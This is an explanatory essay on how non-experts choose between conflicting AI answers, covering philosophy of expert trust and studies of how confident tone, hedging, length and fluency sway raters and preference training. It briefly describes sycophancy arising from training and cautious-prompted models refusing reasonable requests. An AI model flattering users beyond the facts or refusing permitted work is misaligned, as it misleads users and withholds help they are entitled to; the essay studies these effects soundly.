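# Fluency, confidence and agreeableness as misleading cues when laypeople compare AI systems

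## How a layperson can judge an adviser who knows more

When two AI systems give different answers to the same question, a person who knows little about the subject still has to decide which answer to act on. Suppose a woman in the United States sells a house that she lived in for ten years and then rented out for two. She asks two chatbots whether she owes tax on the profit. One answer is that the whole gain is exempt because she lived there long enough. The other is that most of the gain is exempt, but she owes tax on the part equal to the depreciation (the yearly deduction for wear on the building) she claimed while she had tenants. Both answers are polite and clearly laid out, and both cite a rule. She does not know the rules, cannot afford an accountant, and has to file her return this week.

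For now, she has only two pieces of text to go on. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied what people do in that position, and much of their work concerns four features of an answer: how confident its wording is, how long and fluent it is, how it uses headings, lists and bold type, and how much it agrees with what the reader already thought. Any of these can draw a reader towards an answer, including a wrong one. This affects other users too, because companies that build AI systems collect large numbers of people's judgements of answers and use them in training.

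In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Philosophers now call this the novice/expert problem, the question of how someone without expertise can justifiably trust one supposed expert over another.

### Two experts and one novice

Most current philosophical discussion starts from *Experts* (Goldman 2001), which is about what Goldman calls the novice/2-expert problem. A layperson has to choose between two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. The novice either has no opinions about the field or does not trust the ones she has, so she cannot test the experts against her own views. She also lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert herself before she has to decide. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a field and the skill to work out true answers to new questions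 in it. People can have a reputation for expertise without being experts, and the novice does not know whether either adviser is one, so Goldman calls them "putative" experts.

Goldman's article is partly a response to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman wanted to know whether a layperson choosing between two experts who disagree could have reasons for her choice. She can't settle it with a general policy of believing what people tell her unless she has grounds for doubt, which some philosophers of testimony defend, because that policy would entitle her to believe each expert taken alone, and she cannot believe both.

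A juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses is in a similar position, and the comparison gives some grounds for hope. The juror did not see the crime. He can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is, and so judge the witnesses without having any independent view of what happened. Goldman looks for the equivalent in the case of intellectual experts, and he lists five possible sources of evidence:

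- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
- agreement from other putative experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", meaning people who can judge expertise, with degrees and other credentials as a special case
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' past track records

He suspects that track records may be the best of these. But a novice has to seek out track records, credentials and third-party opinions, while the arguments usually come with the advice. The woman with the tax return already has the arguments on her screen, so she has a practical reason to start with them, whatever their merits as evidence.

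### Learning from an argument one cannot check

Anyone can check some of what an expert says. Goldman calls a statement exoteric if the novice can find out whether it is true, now or later, and esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and she cannot. In the tax case, the dates of the tenancy and the subtraction of purchase price from sale price are exoteric. The rule on depreciation and the claim that it limits the exemption are esoteric. She may understand every word of an esoteric statement without being able to assess it, and a chatbot's answer in plain English can consist almost entirely of such statements.

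A statement that is esoteric now can later become one that anyone can check. Goldman's example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. For ordinary people in 2000 that was esoteric, since they could only guess. On the day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it happens. This is how novices can check an expert's track record at all, though it doesn't help someone who needs the answer sooner.

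Esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check, make up a large part of most expert arguments. In what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification, a hearer believes a conclusion because she has good grounds for believing the premises and for thinking that they support it. A novice usually lacks both kinds of grounds. She cannot tell whether the premises are true, and when two experts disagree about whether the premises strongly support the conclusion, she cannot tell who is right.

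The alternative is indirect argumentative justification, in which the novice infers from how well someone argues that this person knows more, without being able to assess the argument itself. She looks for dialectical superiority, which Goldman insists is not mere skill in debating. In his example, whenever one expert, here called Burke, offers evidence for her conclusion, the other, Adams, produces an apparent rebuttal, but Burke never manages to produce one against Adams's evidence. The novice can see this pattern even though she does not know whether Adams's rebuttals are any good or how much Adams's unrebutted evidence is worth. Goldman thinks she may reasonably take the pattern as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that Adams has more information about the question or a better method of using it.

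A user can turn two separate chatbot answers into a debate of this sort by pasting each answer into the other system and asking for a reply. If one system then responds specifically to every point and the other only restates its original position, the user has roughly the situation that Goldman describes.

The layperson then makes what philosophers call an inference to the best explanation, concluding that the hypothesis that best accounts for what she has observed is probably true. She saw that Adams had answers and Burke did not, so she concludes that Adams probably knows more. She then infers that the person who knows more is more likely to have reached the true conclusion. She can do this without having Adams's own reasons for that conclusion. She needs only a reason to think that Adams's reasons are better than Burke's, and Goldman criticizes Hardwig for giving this possibility too little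 attention.

Seen in this way, the inference is only as good as the competition is weak. Other things could account for the same performance. Adams may have rehearsed, or Burke may be a poor speaker with an excellent grasp of the subject. A little probability theory makes the dependence exact. Let D be the observation that Adams rebuts and Burke does not, and let K be the hypothesis that Adams knows more. What the observation is worth to the novice depends on the ratio

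P(D | K) / P(D | not K)

that is, on how much more often such a performance occurs when the better performer knows more than when she does not. Suppose the figures are 60 per cent and 20 per cent. The ratio is then 3, and a novice who began by thinking the experts equally likely to know more should end up three to one in favour of Adams, a probability of 75 per cent. If preparation enables people who do not know more to perform like this 60 per cent of the time as well, the ratio falls to 1 and she has learned nothing. Goldman uses a ratio of this form elsewhere in the article, to show that the agreement of a guru's blind followers adds nothing to the guru's opinion, and the arithmetic carries over.

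Goldman is even more cautious about judging experts by their manner. An expert may reply quickly and smoothly because she has already thought the objection through, so smoothness has some connection to knowledge. But Goldman calls such signs "far more tenuous", and he warns that polish can make skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses seem better informed than they are. He also cites the legal theorist Scott Brewer, who observes that demeanour is an especially untrustworthy guide where there is a lucrative market for it. The sophists of ancient Greece supplied such a market, and adversarial legal systems supply one now, because lawyers pay for witnesses who will impress a jury. A knowledgeable manner may be a fair sign of knowledge where nobody gains by seeming knowledgeable, but it becomes less reliable as people start to pay for it.

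### The coached debater

Later philosophers have pressed this worry much further than Goldman did. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, concentrates on cases in which the expert's interests differ from the layperson's, as they may with a salesman, a lawyer or a politician, so that somebody has a motive to coach the expert's performance. He argues that there is virtually no limit to what coaching can achieve, because the novice does not attend to the content of the exchange. A good coach would teach an expert to respond confidently to every possible objection, including those she cannot really answer. People already coach court witnesses, election candidates and sales staff in this way.

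Guerrero's summary of dialectical superiority includes speaking fluidly and not seeming rattled, which Goldman had treated separately as weaker evidence. The objection might therefore seem to apply only to the weaker part of the proposal. I do not hold...

with that reading, because the novice in his example counts *apparent* rebuttals. She cannot tell a sound one from an empty one. A debater who has prepared something that sounds like a rebuttal for each likely point will therefore pass the stricter test along with the looser one. It takes more work, since the prepared reply has to fit what the opponent actually said, but a well-funded party can pay for the work.

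Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, draws the stronger conclusion that well-prepared debaters should "outshine genuine experts every single time", unless the experts are skilled debaters too. His main example is the public dispute over climate change, which he thinks persists partly because both sides seem to laypeople to have good arguments and replies. He cites no experiment to support this expectation, and "every single time" is probably too strong. Levy allows that dialectical superiority separates people who have little familiarity with an issue, or little skill in argument, from the rest. A novice can therefore use it to rule out an adviser who plainly knows little about the issue, but it doesn't help her choose between two fluent advisers, which is when she most needs help.

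In *Experts*, Grundmann considers repairing the test by counting only good objections and correct answers, and finds a dilemma. If the novice counts replies of any quality, she can apply the test, but a quack may do as well as a competent expert, or better. If she counts only correct replies, the test becomes reliable, but she must already be an expert to apply it. Grundmann therefore gives dialectical competence no substantial weight. He advises laypeople to set the arguments aside, recognise experts by their membership of a properly functioning scientific community, and follow the consensus within it.

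### Whether the novice must already trust someone

More broadly, Levy accepts that all five of Goldman's sources of evidence are sensible to consult and that people do consult them, but he denies that they can lead a person who trusts the wrong sources to the right ones. Agreement among experts counts for little if they merely copy one another, so a novice has to judge whether they are independent enough. But scientists rightly defer to one another all the time, and how much deference is healthy varies from field to field, so only someone who knows the field can tell. Credentials raise a similar difficulty, because both sides of a long-running dispute can include people with excellent ones.

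So when people apply the criteria, Levy argues, they extend trust that they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities comes to trust their professors, while someone who trusts other institutions comes to trust the people those institutions endorse, and may be just as conscientious about it. Levy grants that extending trust intelligently has some value, and he does not conclude that trust is groundless. He would focus on changing the environment in which people choose, so that signals of trustworthiness correspond better to reliability. His model is commerce, where societies developed regulation, trade associations and stock exchanges to partly replace sellers' personal reputations once buyers could no longer rely on them.

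Anderson (2011) took a more hopeful view well before Levy wrote. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she argues that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can judge whether people giving scientific testimony are expert, honest and responsive to criticism. To show this, she uses the case of climate change and relies only on the first few results of a simple Google search or prominent links from them. Starting from Wikipedia, she quickly finds a survey in which 97 per cent of climatologists who actively publish on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to it.

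One of Anderson's criteria, dialogic irrationality, resembles Goldman's dialectical superiority. People are dialogically irrational when they repeat a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. In her example, someone who rejects evolution asserts that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the original assertion. A layperson who knows nothing about fossils can see that repeating the claim lacks even the form of a rational response.

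Anderson's test can disqualify an adviser who ignores objections, but it cannot help a layperson choose between two advisers who both respond. In her example, the denier could have replied that two of the animals in the series were reptiles and so could not be ancestors of whales. Anderson says this reply would have had the form of a rational response, though not the content. The layperson could not have faulted it under her test, and it is exactly the reply a coach would supply.

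Anderson knows that many people do not reach the conclusions her method would give them. She cites polls in which the share of Americans who believed that most scientists think global warming is occurring fell from 65 per cent in 2006 to 50 per cent in 2010. She thinks people are able to judge experts but often are not disposed to, partly because they tend to find experts credible when the message suits their own values. She describes an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which participants saw photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author described global warming as a high risk, 89 per cent of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, against 23 per cent of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same author described the risk as low, 51 per cent of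 the first group and 86 per cent of the second agreed.

Anderson thinks the criteria already work and the task is to get people to use them, while Levy thinks they work only for people who already place their trust well. Anderson's demonstration does not settle this, because she did the search herself rather than testing laypeople, and she began by relying on Wikipedia, which she defends as a reasonable starting point. Levy would call that an extension of trust. That seems to me a fair description, but Anderson's approach is still useful, since a great many people do trust a reasonable starting point and could investigate further from there than they do.

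### Cues, ratings and three kinds of choice

Researchers who study these questions experimentally use the plainer term "cue" for an observable feature of an answer that a person uses to judge the answer's accuracy or its author's competence. Dialectical superiority, a confident tone and a neat table are all cues.

Cue validity is how often a cue points to the better adviser when two advisers differ on it. Suppose that in each of 200 pairs, one adviser gives longer answers than the other, and that the adviser with the longer answers is more accurate in 120 pairs. Length then has a validity of 60 per cent. At 50 per cent a cue is no better than a coin toss, and below that it points to the worse adviser more often than not. A cue's validity depends on the setting and can change, as Brewer's remark about markets implies. Validity is also separate from how much people rely on a cue, and they may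 rely heavily on one that is no better than chance.

Calibration is how closely an adviser's confidence, as she expresses it or as a listener perceives it, matches how often she is right. If she is right nine times out of ten when she says she is 90 per cent sure, she is well calibrated at that level.

Much of the evidence about AI systems comes from crowd raters, paid or volunteer non-specialists who score or compare AI answers. On questions outside their knowledge, they are in the position of Goldman's novice. They often make pairwise comparisons, picking whichever of two answers seems better. This is quick and spares them from deciding what a score of seven out of ten means, but it records only which answer they preferred, not whether either was true.

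Preference training uses such judgements to adjust a model towards answers that people, or a model of their ratings, score highly. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically collect many comparisons, fit a second model to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and then adjust the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. If raters reward a cue along with accuracy, training can strengthen that cue too. One possible result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or merits support.

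A person may use a cue to rate one answer, to choose between two answers, or to choose an adviser for future use. Rating one answer requires knowing whether it is likely to be true. Choosing between two requires knowing only which is better, although both may be wrong. When she chooses an adviser, the accuracy of today's answer matters mainly as a sample of what the adviser will do later. Guerrero draws a related distinction for human experts between whether someone is an expert, whether she is more expert than a rival, whether she is sincere, and whether this particular piece of testimony is likely to be true. These questions can have different answers, since an expert may be sincere and still wrong on the point at hand.

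A user who can tell which of two answers is right may still choose the worse adviser. Suppose one system answers 90 per cent of tax questions correctly and another 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. Only the better system will be right on 18 per cent of questions, and only the worse system on 8 per cent. The worse system is therefore right in about 31 per cent of the cases where exactly one of them is. A user who judged one such case correctly, and then kept using the system that got it right, would end up with the worse adviser nearly a third of the time.

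## Confident wording

Of the four features, confidence is the most direct cue to how far a reader should trust an answer. In the tax case, "definitely exempt" suggests that the chatbot is relying on a settled rule, while "may be exempt" suggests that she should look further. Goldman gave a speaker's manner little weight as evidence, but going by confidence is sensible among people who deal with one another repeatedly. The reasons it works there help explain why it can fail with AI.

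### Why confidence is a reasonable cue among people

Most people have some idea of how much they know. If they feel more confident when they are right, and express about as much confidence as they feel, a listener who sides with the more confident of two speakers will do better than chance. Psychologists call this strategy the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone studied it in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), where participants compared two financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was well calibrated and the other gave more extreme, overconfident estimates. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, apparently because they took his confidence as a sign of knowledge.

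However, confidence can also hurt a speaker's credibility. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney et al., 2007) found that confident witnesses were at first more credible than hesitant ones. But when a witness turned out to be wrong about a detail, the mistake hurt her credibility more if she had been sure of it, and a hesitant witness who made the same mistake could end up more credible than a confident one.

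Those listeners were reasoning well. Suppose a witness says she is 90 per cent sure of each detail, and the listener wonders whether she is well calibrated or is right only 60 per cent of the time. A mistake is four times as likely in the second case (40 per cent against 10), so a single mistake quadruples the odds that she is overconfident. If she had claimed to be only 60 per cent sure, a mistake would be 40 per cent likely in either case, so the listener could not use it to judge her calibration.

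Confident advisers lose credibility for a mistake only if the listener finds out about it. Sah, Moore and MacCoun tested this in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013). When participants learned how accurate the advisers had been, they rated confident but inaccurate ones low on credibility. When that information was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying an adviser's record the more confident he was, so a confident tone can discourage people from checking accuracy.

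So the heuristic works only with feedback that is easy to get, reasonably quick and traceable to the adviser. A person who asks a chatbot for directions gets such feedback within the hour. The woman with the tax return may not hear from the tax authority for two years, if at all, and by then the company may have replaced the system that advised her.

### What raters miss in an assertive answer

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone affects people's judgements of accuracy. They had AI models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions in different tones. A hidden instruction told the model either to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the subject very well. A baseline version had no such instruction. The models, now several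 generations old, were Cohere's Command 6B and 52B, Falcon 40B Instruct, MPT 30B Instruct and Llama 2 13B Chat.

Crowd raters then assessed the answers without seeing the instructions. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked specific kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex the language was. The second group was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Because the instruction could have changed how many errors an answer actually contained, Hosking and colleagues also annotated 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. They call these "expert" annotations, in quotation marks, and concede that they are not strictly unbiased.

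The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found an error. An inconsistency here means the answer misrepresented something in the user's request.

| Tone requested | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistencies: crowd | Inconsistencies: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

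The crowd missed errors everywhere. As the tone became more assertive, the authors found more factual errors, but the crowd found fewer. Someone who chose a tone based on the crowd's figures would pick the assertive answers, which by the authors' count contained factual errors about twice as often as the cautious ones.

However, the instruction to sound uncertain in the cautious condition changed the content of the answers as well as their wording. It raised the share of answers in which the model refused a reasonable request from 3.5 per cent to 24 per cent. When asked for a sloe gin recipe in this condition, Command 52B replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main analysis and report that including them makes no significant difference to the conclusions. But leaving them out doesn't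 make the remaining answers comparable, since those may come disproportionately from easier requests. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

The comparison between the assertive answers and the baseline is safer because it does not involve the cautious instruction. The gap between the authors' count of factual errors and the crowd's still widened, from 16 percentage points for the baseline to 22 for the assertive answers. Tone does seem to have made raters miss errors, even if the cautious condition exaggerates how much.

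Another test by Hosking and colleagues suggests how this could happen. They showed raters some answers that the same model had written to a different request. The raters were told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but they still marked these answers down for factual errors, even though an irrelevant answer is no less accurate. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression early and let it influence their more specific judgements. An assertive tone could improve that impression. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, which is a concern for preference training, though good answers may also strike people as assertive.

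### Confident falsehoods and admissions of ignorance

People may also prefer a confident answer even when they know it is false. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) reports four experiments with a total of 300 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant chose between two ChatGPT responses five times. The study predates 2025, but its design separates being fooled by an answer from liking it.

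In the first experiment, participants chose between two versions of the same text, some of it false. One version was plain, and the other had true statements in bold and underlined, and false ones in grey and crossed out. Participants chose the plain version about 60 per cent of the time (the abstract says 61). This is limited evidence of a preference for falsehoods, because both versions contained them and participants commented that the plain one looked neater. The statistical test also treated each person's five choices as independent. If each participant had chosen the same way all five times, the effective sample would be 74 people instead of 370 choices, and chance could fairly easily produce a 60 per cent majority.

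Another experiment used questions about recent events that ChatGPT had no information about. The instructions explained that one response warned that ChatGPT might not have the answer and the other gave a false answer. Participants chose the false answer about 70 per cent of the time. This result would hold under the same pessimistic assumption about the sample.

Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues then repeated both experiments with an added task. After choosing a response, participants saw only that one and had to judge whether a particular sentence in it was true. If they got it wrong, they had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. The preference for the plain version over the marked one fell to 51 per cent, no different from an even split, but the preference for confident falsehoods over admissions of ignorance barely changed, at 68 per cent.

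The results probably differed because the consequence mattered more to one choice than to the other. The marked text gave participants the answers to the follow-up question, so they had a reason to choose it. In the other experiment, participants already knew from the instructions that one response was false, and 85 per cent of those who chose it still answered the question correctly, so they lost little by choosing it. They also didn't have to act on the response, and someone who needed the answer to file a tax return might choose differently. When asked directly, participants in all four experiments rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some said that an admission of ignorance made them trust ChatGPT more.

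*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write a correct answer and a deliberately false one to each of 36 questions on which people often hold mistaken beliefs, such as whether cracking one's knuckles does harm. The 599 participants were not told which answers were false. Each judged 18 responses, and for most participants two or four of these were refusals.

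On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at about 3.9 on average and that of false answers at about 3.1, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Yet they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Refusals without a reason scored only about 1.2 for satisfaction. Adding a short reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no reliable difference when refusals were twice as common.

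Nahar and colleagues found that systems that sometimes declined to answer gained no credibility when they did answer. Participants judged their answers to be no more accurate, and no more confident, than those of the system that always answered. Participants got no feedback on which answers were false, so they could not tell whether a refusal had spared them a mistake. By contrast, Nahar and colleagues cite research in which people did not necessarily mark human advisers down for expressing uncertainty, and in which varying confidence from one prediction to the next sometimes made an adviser seem more expert.

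Nahar and colleagues measured each participant's "need for cognitive closure", a dislike of leaving questions open. Participants who scored high on it gave the system that never refused to answer better overall ratings than the systems that sometimes refused. They also distinguished less sharply between correct and false answers, rating correct ones 0.72 points more accurate, compared with 0.93 points among participants who scored low.

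### What hedging does to reliance

A system can also answer and say how unsure it is. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* by asking 404 participants medical questions and giving some participants help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and gave more accurate answers themselves. An exploratory analysis traced the improvement to participants following wrong answers less often, though they still sometimes did. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant.

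Small differences in phrasing may greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people would rely on an answer introduced by each of a long list of phrases. They would do so 4 per cent of the time for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84 per cent for "I am sure it's" and 96 per cent for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements for each phrase, so the difference between 84 and 96 means little, but the difference between 4 and 84 is too large to dismiss.

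Hedging protects people only if the system hedges wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a reader accepts 80 per cent of plain answers and 30 per cent of hedged ones. With no hedges, she accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. If the system hedges 20 answers at random, she accepts 56 right and 14 wrong, so she accepts fewer answers but is no better at telling right from wrong. If 15 of the 20 hedges fall on wrong answers, she accepts about 62 right and 8 or 9 wrong. The gain comes from calibration, and she can't tell from a single hedged answer whether the system is calibrated.

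Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, show a drawback of hedging when the answers are good. Their 304 participants rated how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, then read an AI response and rated the same statement again. The AI was always right about the factual claims, but participants did not know this and received no feedback.

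Each response came in three tones. The low-confidence version contained hedges, the high-confidence version contained words such as "undoubtedly", and the medium version had neither. A language model rewrote the medium version to make the other two, keeping the content the same. Keeping the content constant avoids much of the problem that refusals caused for Hosking and colleagues.

Plain wording, which conveyed medium confidence, moved people most. On a 100-point scale, participants shifted towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Compared with the hedged response, only the plain one made participants significantly more likely to change sides. Adding detail, in the form of extra facts, statistics and citations, also led to larger shifts and made participants more likely to change sides. Detail and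 tone appeared to have separate effects, so the often-repeated finding that detailed answers of medium confidence are the most persuasive reflects two advantages added together.

Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may put people off, and they cite an earlier experiment with a similar result. But their statistical models compared the plain and emphatic versions with the hedged one, not with each other, so the evidence that emphasis backfires is weaker than the evidence that hedging makes a message less persuasive. The label "medium" can also mislead. Wu and colleagues noticed that the model's responses contained no hedges by default, so the most persuasive tone in their experiment was roughly the one a user would have got anyway. A reader who watches for words like "undoubtedly" may therefore overlook the tone that persuaded people most.

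### Whether perceived confidence carries information

Nahar and colleagues have some evidence that confidence is more common in true answers than in false ones, which suggests that it is not only a matter of style. They asked participants to estimate, from 0 to 100 per cent, how confident the AI was in each answer. Their estimates averaged 9.5 points higher for correct answers than for false ones (95 per cent confidence interval 6.8 to 12.2), and were far lower for refusals than for either.

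That difference is modest but in the right direction, and it comes from newer models than those Hosking and colleagues used. It may also understate what a reader could learn from ordinary errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the false answers on request, using the correct answer as a guide. A model that makes a mistake of its own might word it differently, but it might equally sound completely sure.

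It is less clear what the figure measures. Participants may have noticed hesitancy in the wording of the false answers. Or they may have doubted an answer for other reasons and assumed that the AI doubted it too, much as the raters in the earlier study let a general impression affect their judgements of fact. Participants rated accuracy, satisfaction and confidence together for each answer, and most adults would have some opinion on many of the questions, such as what happens to someone who swallows chewing gum. The difference matters to the woman with the tax return, who has no opinion about depreciation. Hesitant wording would help her, but she would get no help if the 9.5 points came from what participants already believed.

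## Length and fluent prose

An answer can persuade people without sounding confident. Added detail also swayed readers in Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues' experiment. Extra detail usually makes an answer longer, and chatbots write it in smooth, grammatical prose. In the tax case, both answers might run to four well-written paragraphs, and the woman would have to decide whether length and polish were evidence of which answer was right about depreciation.

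### Two routes from text to trust

Fluent prose can mislead partly because it is easy to read. People tend to treat the ease of taking in information, which psychologists call "processing fluency", as a sign of truth. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students to rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on a scale from 1 to 7 in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the new statements stayed about level. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested ease more directly by printing statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance,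 and the others only about as often as chance.

Half a point on a seven-point scale is a small effect, but it could decide which of two answers someone prefers when they otherwise seem equally good.

A long answer also looks thorough. A reader who cannot assess the reasons can still see that there are many of them, and may infer that the adviser has looked into the matter. Academics, too, find longer peer reviews more persuasive and informative, even when the extra length adds no information.

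These two routes can conflict, since padding and technical vocabulary make a text slower to read but also make it look more learned. Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, analysed three collections of votes on chatbot answers. In two of them, users tended to prefer the answer with the more complex vocabulary, which ease of reading alone would not predict. The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether those users chose well.

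### What readers think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test that ranges from high-school to professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions. The researchers picked about 350 questions for each model and deliberately included many that were hard for it, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time.

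The 301 participants each saw 40 questions. For each question, they read the model's answer with an explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. If the question was multiple-choice, they then also picked their own answer.

The researchers measured the model's confidence as a probability, which participants never saw. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so the researchers could compare the probability GPT-3.5 gave to option C, for example, with those it gave to the other options. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

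The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's. To find each error, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the answers into bins by level of confidence. In each bin they took the distance between average confidence and the share of answers that were correct, and then they averaged these distances, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

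ECE stands for expected calibration error, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. In an invented example, a model gives 50 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 44 right, then gives 50 more with 50 per cent confidence and gets 23 right. It is off by 2 points in the first bin and 4 in the second, so its ECE is 3 points. Readers have 90 per cent confidence in all 100 answers, but only 67 are right, so their ECE is 23 points. The calibration gap is the difference between the two, 20 points.

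Good calibration would not be enough to help someone choose. Readers who gave each of those 100 answers a 67 per cent chance of being correct would have no calibration error, but they would not know which ones to believe. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The discrimination gap is the model's score minus the readers' score.

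In another invented example, a model gives two correct answers and two wrong ones. Its confidence is 90 and 60 per cent for the correct answers, and 70 and 30 per cent for the wrong ones. The correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the model's score is 0.75. A reader's confidence is 85 and 80 per cent for the correct answers, and 90 and 75 per cent for the wrong ones. The correct answer has the higher confidence in only two pairs, so her score is 0.5 and the gap between the two scores is 0.25.

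The real discrimination gaps were narrower, between 0.14 and 0.19. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and people who read their ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The readers' calibration error was also much larger than the models' in all three groups, on the multiple-choice questions mainly because the readers trusted the answers too much. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at judging the model's answers on it.

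A second experiment used explanations of three lengths, each with three levels of expressed certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"). The long versions had a median length of between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones between 24 and 34. The briefest versions stated the answer and the level of certainty in about nine words and gave no reasons.

Participants were more confident in the answer after a short explanation than after none, and more confident still after a long one. Every version gave the same answer, so a longer explanation could not make it more likely to be correct. Long explanations also did not help participants tell correct answers from wrong ones, as discrimination was 0.54 with them and 0.57 with no explanation.

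The difference between short and long explanations is better evidence of a length effect than the difference between no explanation and a short one, because an adviser who can give some reason may deserve more trust than one who gives none. But the long explanations also made additional points, so participants may have been responding to apparent content as well as length.

Expressed certainty also had a strong effect on participants' confidence, and Steyvers and colleagues used this to estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They filtered the responses from the second experiment, keeping only those where the wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. In this filtered set, both gaps were narrower for all three models than with ordinary explanations, although participants' calibration generally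 remained worse than the models'. Because this was a simulation and not a working system, participants could not learn over time that the hedges reflected the model's confidence.

Matched wording did not help participants give better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, whereas the answers they rejected were right 39 per cent of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to replace it. Recognising a doubtful answer is more useful outside an experiment, where someone preparing a tax return could look up the rule on depreciation or ask someone else.

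### Errors, brevity and bad grammar

The participants in that study judged one answer at a time. In *Style Over Substance* (first circulated in 2023), Wu and Aji (2025) had people choose between two answers with known flaws. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and the researchers edited them where necessary. Some versions were correct. Others contained invented names or wrong numbers (minor errors), false facts and bad advice (major errors), or the spelling and grammatical mistakes of someone learning English. Each type came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50.

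The judges were 377 crowd raters and 20 "experts". The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. Wu and Aji converted the judges' choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A version with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts |
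|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

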